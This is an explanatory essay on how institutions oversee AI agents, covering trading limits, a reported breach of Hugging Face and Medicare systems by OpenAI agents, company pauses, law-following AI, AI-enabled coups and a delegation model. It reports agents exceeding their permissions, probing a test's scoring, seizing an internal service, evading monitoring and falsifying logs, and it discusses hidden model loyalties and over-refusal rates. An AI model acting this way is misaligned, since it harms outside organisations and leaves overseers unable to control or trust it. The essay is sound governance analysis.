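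ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 places responsibility on the trading firm. A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The rules still apply when a trader authorises each order, if a computer chose the order's price or timing. ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A firm whose model learns continuously from the market might find retesting difficult, because it would never have a final version to test.

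Preset limits also become weaker if a program learns where they are. The fund's program in 2010 responded only to volume, and Knight's router was broken, so neither acted to avoid a halt. An AI agent trained to make money could learn by trial and error, even without any intent to deceive, that orders just below a size limit go through, or that an order any one broker would reject goes through when split among several. Regulators could look for such patterns afterwards, but by then the trades would have moved the price.

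### Hospitals, armies and government offices

Preset limits suit share trading because price and volume are easy to measure, a short halt does little harm in a market that closes every night, and exchanges can cancel some trades. Trading programs have also mostly not acted in anticipation of what the regulator will do. Other institutions share only some of these advantages.

A hospital can measure a drug dose, and many infusion pumps already block doses above a maximum that its pharmacists have set, but it can't check whether a diagnosis is right at the moment a program makes it. Doctors can manage for an afternoon without software that reads routine scans, if enough of them can still read scans themselves, but they can't switch off a ventilator for 15 minutes when a patient needs it to breathe. They can correct a wrong prescription before the patient takes it, but they can't undo a wrong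 operation. Training doesn't normally reward a diagnostic program for predicting what its supervisors will do, though a program trained to increase billing income might learn what auditors overlook.

An army can count strikes and limit where a weapon may fire, but it has no reliable measure of whether the person in a building is a fighter. It can't undo a strike, and a halt could make it lose the battle. The enemy also studies the army's systems and would try to trigger any automatic halt it discovered. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army set one limit in advance, on civilian deaths per strike, but it was so high that even perfect enforcement would have prevented few of the deaths critics object to.

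A government office that collects debts comes closest to a stock market. It can count its letters and refund people's money, and it can stop demanding repayment for a month with little harm. Stopping benefit payments for a month would do more harm, because people need the money for food and rent. The software doesn't usually adjust to expected oversight, although the Robodebt officials who misled the Ombudsman did.

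Robodebt multiplied the weekly number of cases by about 50, so an automatic limit that halted the scheme when that number doubled would have stopped it almost at once. But the officials running the scheme wanted the increase, and they would have raised the limit if they had controlled it. The fund that sold $4.1 billion of futures in 2010 could not change the limit that paused trading, because the exchange controlled it.

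## Firms: AI companies supervising their own agents

When an AI company uses its own agents, usually no outside body like the futures exchange sets limits on them. The company writes the agents' instructions, decides which systems they can access, monitors them and chooses when to shut them down, much as an employer manages staff.

Employers usually limit each person's access and budget, have a manager review the work, and dismiss anyone who breaks the rules badly enough, rather than watching people all day. Restricted access and review work on software too, but dismissal works less well. Dismissing an employee removes the offender, and the threat of it deters people who need their salary. When thousands of agents run on one model, removing one leaves the same tendencies in all the others. The company may have to withdraw the model and lose the work of every agent that runs on it.

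### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's working software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. By Anthropic's definition, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The company used its own models to rate the work.

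OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The companies reported all these figures themselves, about systems they sell. The figures measure who did the work but not who controlled it. Neither company's figure shows how many of the merged changes somebody read closely enough to reject, which a manager would want to know.

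In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every organisation keep a register of its agents. Each entry would name an owner, state the agent's purpose in one line, limit its permissions to what that purpose needs, and set a date on which the agent stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would record what the agent did, since agents can falsify their own logs. The proposal addresses the common problem of agents that keep following instructions after the person who gave them has changed jobs. In one survey, 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. A vendor of control tools paid for the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the number as rough.

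### Twenty-three days from the first alert

Between May and July 2026, during training and testing, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian government, without permission. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised activity around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

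On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Its report says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand what the agents' communication with one another meant. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

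Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face contained it, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Another internal alert led OpenAI to start an investigation on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

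The 23 days between 27 June and 20 July are the most instructive part of the case. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the on-call staff lacked the authority to stop the test, and stopping it would have delayed some research without cutting off any customers. They had a better fallback than the insurer's manager in the earlier example. But they did not understand what they were seeing, and the people above them did not know enough to ask. Rosenbacke and colleagues count about two months between the first visible signs in May and the July audit that explained them, and argue that companies should record this interval as a measure of how well they are governed.

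This happened partly because OpenAI was not monitoring this kind of work closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it thought most dangerous and had not covered all runs that used tools. The company has since changed both the software and the rule for staff. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

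Staff now need a reason to carry on, rather than a reason to stop as they did in June. This is an improvement, but the system may take up to 30 minutes to raise the alarm. The agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over one weekend, or well over 200 an hour. At that rate, they could still take a couple of hundred actions before a team that met both deadlines intervened. Automated investigators also do the first rounds of checking, so staff see only what the software passes on.

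### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The Australian government waited much longer to learn of a breach by an OpenAI agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics service run by Medicare, the national health insurer. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

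OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of old runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The government took nine days to pass the message up to the Prime Minister's office, which heard 92 days after the breach. OpenAI had taken up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

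Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had learned to give warnings even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written. A government in that position relies on the company it is trying to oversee for its information.

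The hearing gave Australians a public account and a commitment to warn them sooner, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

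### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI halted several things between July and September, and the press often called all of them "the pause". The table lists them separately. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and Astra is the model OpenAI released in September.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 July | The cybersecurity test, then all training and use of the research model mainly responsible | Evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Case by case, under tighter restrictions |
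| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | As each piece of work met the rules |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | After two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | It wanted more evidence of how its models behave | 28 August |
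| 20 September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 1 October |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns | Still on hold in mid-November |

The September stop was much faster than the July one. OpenAI spotted the problem and began the pause on the same day, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

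Unlike the others, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra kept a nearly finished product off the market. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests. An employer would probably refuse to promote a brilliant employee for the same reason.

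It is harder to say who gave the orders. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI explains the pause in some detail but writes "we" throughout and names nobody who decided on it. That would not satisfy Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose first question is who inside the organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes. They ask for a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested in front of an independent observer. OpenAI can supply the dates and has certainly used its power to stop.

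### Who inside the company can say no

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The advisers have expertise but cannot block a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The advisory group "may" review these decisions but is not required to.

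OpenAI's board committee can halt a model's release, a power that the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on when the company restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The attorneys general also required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when making safety and security decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases.

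Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, doubts that the committee can do the job. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have any staff. As of September, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The campaign doesn't know whether anybody told the committee about the warnings in May and June. A committee that meets occasionally can hold back a release that is weeks away, but only the staff on duty were close enough to stop the test on 27 June.

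Staff can therefore be the most important people in the chain, as long as they can refuse safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish her for it. A researcher who holds shares in her employer and knows a rival is training a similar model has more to lose by refusing than a car worker does by pulling the cord. However, the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra were evidently heard.

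OpenAI wrote some of its rules for Astra while it was already dealing with the model, whereas market regulators had set their rules for trading halts long before a crash. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to make an update before any model reached the "critical" level, but it classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity without making that update.

### Who outside the company can say no

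In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who would work inside the company with an employee's access. Anthropic's Amodei compared them to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out three things that make bank supervision work: the bank can't stop a supervisor's pay because it dislikes her findings, everyone knows which step she will take after a warning, and she can ultimately order the bank to stop. An evaluator who can only inspect, warn and publish is closer to an auditor, whose report tends to arrive after the training run. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could find in October, no laboratory had said who outside the company could stop any of its work.

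They would pay supervisors from a pooled fund and let the supervisors block a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a closed environment. A laboratory could agree to this by contract, without a new law at first, though its rivals would not have to follow. The only immediate request is for laboratories to publish information, including how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

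OpenAI's use of outside reviewers shows the value and the weakness of the present arrangement. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's own report describes agents looking for the answers. This disagreement shows that the reviewers were willing to contradict their client. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decision on 27 June not to stop the test.

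In a separate pilot review, the same two organisations found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the organisations had not verified the fixes.

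Governments have so far mostly asked for controls inside the firm. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Illinois has put audits into state law, so companies can't drop them as easily as the accord. An auditor with a legal right of access may still have no power to stop a training run.

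California can penalise a company that breaks its published safety framework, so the penalty's reach depends on which framework counts. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain argues that it is weaker than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and mainly covers models released to customers. If that reading is right, it would have placed few requirements on an internal research model like the one that led the July attack.

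The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, is also investigating. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, so it need not accept a seven-day period chosen by the company. Like the Australian committee, however, it is examining past events.

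Rosenbacke and colleagues expect most investors to push for less caution, even though they would lose money if a company's agents did serious damage. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments on that scale needs new models to sell. OpenAI's investors have less direct power than most shareholders, because the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but the company still needs their money.

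### Stopping by choice

The case for trusting these firms is better than it looked in July. OpenAI stopped work repeatedly and held back a product its customers were expecting. It says its new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It is also spending more than US$500,000 a day to search old records for further incidents.

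Anthropic then delayed a model before anything had gone wrong with it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would begin early training of its next model in January instead of November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. It announced these changes 11 days after its stock market debut, when new shareholders might have preferred news of a product. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei admitting to "costly delays".

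These costs are hard to check from outside, and pauses may bring some savings. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Computers freed by a pause in training can presumably serve customers. Anthropic's delay is also partial, since smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

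The stronger reason for doubt is that the companies decided everything themselves. OpenAI's July and August stops came after its agents had harmed another company. OpenAI then chose what to pause, tested its own repairs, restarted on 1 October and told the public on 23 October. If it had restarted too early, outsiders would have been at risk for three weeks before they could object. No outsider in these cases ordered a stop that the company opposed, so nobody knows what would happen if one tried.

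Competition makes it less certain that a company will stop voluntarily next time. Altman told his staff in September that he was considering a pause coordinated with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui notes that the rivals may not agree. A company that pauses alone for six weeks gives every competitor six weeks to catch up, and its managers will remember this when they next have to judge an ambiguous alert. The dates suggest that executives at these firms can act fast once they believe there is a problem, but they have less reason to look for one.

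Both companies now say they want rules that would bind their rivals too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose safety and security requirements and to support independent assessments. Amodei's more detailed proposal for a federal law would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it, and to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that proved too dangerous. Congress has not passed such a law, so Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin.

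## Systems that refuse unlawful orders

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. A perfectly obedient AI system would be safer in that respect but would create another problem, because constitutional government depends partly on people who sometimes disobey. A president who wants to do something illegal needs clerks to process it, lawyers to defend it and perhaps soldiers to enforce it. Any of them can refuse, resign or report it. If obedient software does their jobs, the president no longer needs their cooperation.

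Commanders depend on soldiers' cooperation, which *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) calls an implicit guardrail. It argues that most soldiers would refuse a direct order to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can attempt. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) notes that American law requires soldiers to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and gives civil servants a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. Employees can also expose abuses they can't stop, and *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that became public because insiders spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

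People are not a reliable check, however. At My Lai, many soldiers obeyed and killed hundreds of villagers. Two of the officials behind Robodebt misled their colleagues or the Ombudsman instead of objecting. Refusal and exposure work best when a plan needs many people. If each of 100 participants had an independent 3% chance of exposing a plan, it would stay secret only about 5% of the time. If software replaced all but three of them, it would stay secret about 91% of the time.

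### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, identifies three ways advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of an established democracy.

One way a leader could use AI to seize power is to replace staff with systems that are loyal only to him. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could withhold their labour. A head of state could end this dependence openly, by automating the army and the civil service in the name of efficiency and having the new systems answer to him. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, because robots and drones that obeyed one person could carry out a coup that human soldiers would refuse to join.

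A model's loyalty could also be secret. A company executive, or a foreign government that had broken into the company, could train a model to appear to serve its official users while working for someone else. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. An army that bought one of those successors might test it thoroughly and find nothing, because the model would behave normally until it had a chance to act on that loyalty.

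The third route is exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, persuasion, weapons design or strategy. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, one project could get far ahead, and the few people who run it could reserve its best systems for themselves. They would then have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that worked without questioning the purpose.

Each route needs a different defence. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that no small group has sole access. Their argument is a projection that depends on AI that can replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a coup requires, and robots can't yet do most of a soldier's work.

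### A president with an opinion on everything

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, lists five ways AI could strengthen an American president without a coup or, he thinks, any new law. Four would extend what a president can do: use emergency powers more often, enforce the law against every minor violation, send huge numbers of personalised government messages, and run secret military operations too fast for Congress to oversee. The fifth would give the president direct control over how officials use all these powers.

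Many American lawyers believe that the Constitution entitles the president to control the whole executive branch. In practice no one could supervise nearly three million employees, and even a hard-working president has had time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein explains how AI could remove this limit. Officials would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule against his preferences. The model could also predict his view on questions he had never considered, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. He would check a few of its decisions from time to time to keep it accurate.

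Rozenshtein's real example covers only the beginning of this process. He says DOGE used a Meta model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation, and he expects the same technology to work on all their messages. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a government inventory of 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, but the count doesn't show how many of them replaced an official's judgement.

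There is a serious case for such control. The Supreme Court has pointed out that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. A civil servant who quietly delays a lawful policy because she dislikes it is overruling the voters, who can't remove her. With direct control, presidents could no longer blame the bureaucracy for their failures, and voters would know whom to hold responsible. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter accept that AI could make government more efficient and more responsive to voters.

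Rozenshtein replies that friction, professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects a country from tyranny. His argument is more convincing for unlawful orders than for lawful ones, since Congress is elected too and an official who upholds its statutes is not defying the voters. The president would also probably gain less control than the theory promises. If the model settled 100,000 questions a month and he checked 20, he would resemble the minister who signs letters she has not read, and much of the real authority would go to the model and whoever trained it.

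### Law as the limit on obedience

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want to keep the efficiency of AI agents while restoring the refusal of unlawful orders. They propose that agents serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them, and that governments use only agents shown to do this. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever that helps its user and the risk of getting caught is low enough.

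They focus on government because punishment works poorly there. In their example, a prison warden fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue the system, because it is not a legal person. The state may be immune from suit, and the medical staff were deceived, so he may have no remedy. The system therefore has to refuse to fake the note in the first place.

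Such an agent would not have to obey every rule. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and care much less about jaywalking. They leave the exact list open.

An agent that judged a disputed order by its own reading of the law might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. Proponents prefer that the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so the agent could not treat an act as lawful because the judge takes bribes, the evidence could be hidden or the president might grant a pardon. This method has a large gap because many rules that bind the executive never come before a court.

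When unsure whether an order is lawful, the system could look up the current law and consult human lawyers in hard cases. Consulting them on every question would make it too slow to be useful. The authors think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may turn out to be illegal, as people do, but they have not settled how much risk is acceptable.

Making AI follow the law differs from giving it good values. A system that follows its own ethics might refuse a lawful order it considers cruel, whereas a law-following one would carry it out. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives these reasons for preferring law: elected legislatures make it, it is written down in recognised sources, it is usually more precise than morality, and courts can settle disagreements about it.

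### What developers tell their models

AI companies already publish rules that combine these approaches. In its constitution for Claude, issued in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed. Claude must never help anyone gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, it should consider whether the person seeking power is using a fair process, acting openly, and still answerable to courts, elections and the press. Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power even if the request comes from Anthropic.

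The late 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies more on legality and on a ranking of whose instructions take priority. It forbids the model to take illegal actions and commits OpenAI not to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. It gives less guidance on how a model should recognise an illegitimate ruler.

A model that follows either document does not fully replace a human employee, because a clerk can refuse an order and then call a journalist, while the model is supposed only to refuse. OpenAI instructs its model not to act as an enforcer of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. Anthropic rules out unauthorised whistleblowing by Claude for now, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement about when whistleblowing would be right.

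The companies also wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the public can't assume that a government's version of a model follows the same rules.

### An order to stop the payments

Suppose a US agency pays a heating allowance of $200 a month to 40,000 households. Its new head wants to end the programme, the recipients sue, and a judge orders the agency to keep paying until she decides the case. On Thursday night, the head tells the AI system that handles the payments to cancel the ones due on Friday.

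Before the agency had this system, a clerk would have had to cancel the payments. She might have known about the court order and refused, or called the agency's lawyers. An obedient system just cancels them. The judge can punish the agency head for contempt and order the money paid, but by then the households have already gone without it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a court order gives a henchman a reason only to keep its user out of trouble, so it might do worse than the obedient system by cancelling the payments and reporting a technical fault.

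A law-following system would check that the court order was still in force and covered these payments. It would then make the payments, tell the agency head why, and perhaps offer to draft a request asking the judge to lift the order. It would not need to decide whether the judge was right, because American law normally requires a party to obey such an order until a court suspends or overturns it.

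The agency head might reply that an appeal court suspended the order an hour ago. The system could check the court's public records and, if it found nothing, keep paying while it asked the agency's lawyers. If she was telling the truth, the government might lose $8 million that it couldn't easily recover, but if she was lying and the system stopped paying, 40,000 households would lose their heating money.

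She might instead produce a Justice Department opinion that the judge had no power to issue the order. The president can interpret the law in ways that bind the executive branch, and the paper leaves open whether Congress could require a system to refuse such an interpretation. A system that predicted court rulings would keep paying, since judges generally expect the government to appeal an order rather than ignore it.

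A system with its own ethics might also have kept paying on Friday. But if the judge ruled a month later that the agency could end the programme, a law-following system would stop the payments. A system that put the households' welfare first might refuse, although nobody had elected or appointed it to decide welfare policy.

The agency head could still switch the system off and cancel the payments herself, which would at least make her personally responsible and leave a record. She could also use more obedient software. To prevent this, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want the government to verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them any of its power. *Rapid fire governance*, a chapter of Fisher's book, adds that Congress should be able to stop paying for the executive's AI computing if it finds unconstitutional conduct.

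### When the law is unclear, unjust or misread

Lawyers disagree about what many laws mean, so a developer who trains an agent to follow them has to choose a method of interpretation. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent following the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one following its spirit must work out the law's purpose, which brings back the moral judgement the proposal was meant to avoid. She also doubts that developers can make either kind reliable, because a model may obey the law only while it is being tested. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the same concern as Kolt about lawful acts that do harm only in huge numbers.

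The dilemma matters less for the worst abuses. Judges with opposite philosophies would probably agree that an agency may not ignore a court order and that an army may not arrest the opposition. An agent that refused only in such cases would still prevent a good deal of harm. Reliability would still be a problem, just as it is when teaching a model ethics.

If a ruler who controls the legislature changes the law, an agent that follows the law would help enforce the new one, even if it closes newspapers or postpones elections. Passing a law takes time and happens in public, which gives opponents a chance to resist. The officials behind Robodebt avoided asking Parliament for a law that would have authorized the scheme. This safeguard fails once a ruler has captured both the legislature and the courts. Anthropic's constitution addresses this case by saying that Claude's support for checks and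 balances need not depend on the law requiring them. That protects against bad laws, but the drawback is that a private company's model then judges which governments are legitimate.

Mistakes would also be more uniform. Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. About 50 will get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice that they are handling the same cases differently. If 1,000 copies of one model with the same error rate replace them, there is a 5% chance that all will be wrong and none will disagree. One correction could fix every copy, but whoever issues it becomes very powerful. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry that a single judge could change how every law-following agent behaved. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

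Finally, a system that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Suppose it receives 100,000 orders a day, of which 100 are unlawful. If it catches 95% of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses only 1% of the rest, it will refuse 95 unlawful orders and 999 lawful ones, so more than nine in ten of its refusals will be mistakes. An office could send all 1,094 to lawyers, since most payments can wait for a review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 182 hours a day, or 27 lawyers working seven hours each.

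Soldiers often can't wait when a system refuses an order. Participants at the 2025 workshop discussed an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the troops relying on it, and the D.C. Circuit treated a similar worry about Claude as a supply-chain risk. Yet Davidson and colleagues think perfect obedience is most dangerous in the armed forces. Designers could reduce this conflict by limiting a military system's refusals to a few orders that a lawful commander would hardly ever give, such as firing on peaceful protesters or detaining members of the legislature.

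## Whether an institution can govern a system it depends on

A system that refuses to fire on protesters protects people against an order that almost nobody should give. But most of what a ministry or a hospital does is lawful and routine, and AI could take over that work one task at a time without anyone giving a bad order. The people in charge would keep all their rights, but their ability to use them would depend largely on what they know and what they would lose by intervening.

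### Why a sensible manager stops checking

Aghion and Tirole have a simple model of the habit of approving work unread. A principal, such as a minister, has formal authority to choose between several projects. Both she and an agent, such as her department or an AI system, investigate them. The principal learns which project suits her best with probability E, and then picks it whatever the agent proposes. The agent learns which project it favours with probability e. If only the agent is informed, the principal rubber-stamps its proposal. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

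The agent's favourite project suits the principal with probability a, which measures how well their aims match. Suppose a suitable project is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one 0. She finds out which project suits her with probability E, and the effort this takes reduces her payoff by E²/2. (Aghion and Tirole use a more general function, but this one keeps the arithmetic short.) The agent is informed with probability e and decides whenever the principal is not informed, which happens in (1 − E)e of all cases. Her expected payoff is then E + (1 − E)ea − E²/2. A small increase in E raises this at rate 1 − ea and lowers it at rate E, so she does best by choosing E = 1 − ea.

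The table compares a minister who relies on a fairly good human department with one who relies on an excellent AI system.

| | Human department | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is informed (e) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Agent's choice suits the minister (a) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Minister informs herself (E) | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Agent decides | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Nobody is informed | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Minister's expected gain | 0.58 | 0.94 |

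The minister can overrule any proposal in both columns, so her formal authority is the same in each. But she makes 60% of the decisions in one and 6% in the other. She makes fewer decisions because doing so gets her better results for less work.

Suppose that a is really 0.6 but the minister still believes it is 0.95. Out of 1,000 decisions, the system makes 931. She expects about 47 of those not to suit her, but the actual number is 372. Her gain is 0.62 instead of 0.94. If she had known the true value of a, she would have informed herself in 41% of cases and gained 0.68. Even 0.62 is more than she got from her human department, so looking at past results would not worry her.

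That comparison overrates the system because it treats an unsuitable decision as no worse than no decision. An unlawful debt or an air strike on the wrong house is much worse. If every unsuitable decision counted as a loss of 1 and she checked as often as before, she would gain 0.24 with the system, less than half the 0.54 she would gain with her department.

She could find out fairly quickly, though. She still informs herself in about 60 of the 1,000 cases, and the system has a proposal in 59 of them. She should disagree with about three of these proposals if a is 0.95, and with about 24 if it is 0.6. She only has to count her disagreements and form her own views from evidence that the system did not select.

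Under the model, a superior also has reasons to check more than 6% of the time. If a decision were worth 10 instead of 1, she would be justified in informing herself in about 60% of cases, even with the better system. Aghion and Tirole's usual argument for leaving subordinates alone, that people show less initiative when a superior often overrules them, presumably doesn't apply to software.

In a variant that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent starts a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. They compare this to impeaching a president. The principal intervenes only when she would lose more by letting the project continue than by stopping it. If going back to manual work for a month would cost a ministry $50 million, it will tolerate a fault that does $40 million of damage in that time. Each experienced official who leaves without being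 replaced makes going back more expensive, so the ministry will tolerate more damage.

### Whether institutions would still serve people they don't need

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people to run. People steer them deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because somebody has to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army.

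A government funded by income tax loses money when its citizens are ill or badly educated, but one funded by taxes on a few AI companies loses much less. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and listen to them less. AI could also replace many of the police and soldiers who might refuse a government's orders or let others overthrow it. People as a whole could lose influence in these ways even if no AI system schemed or disobeyed its user.

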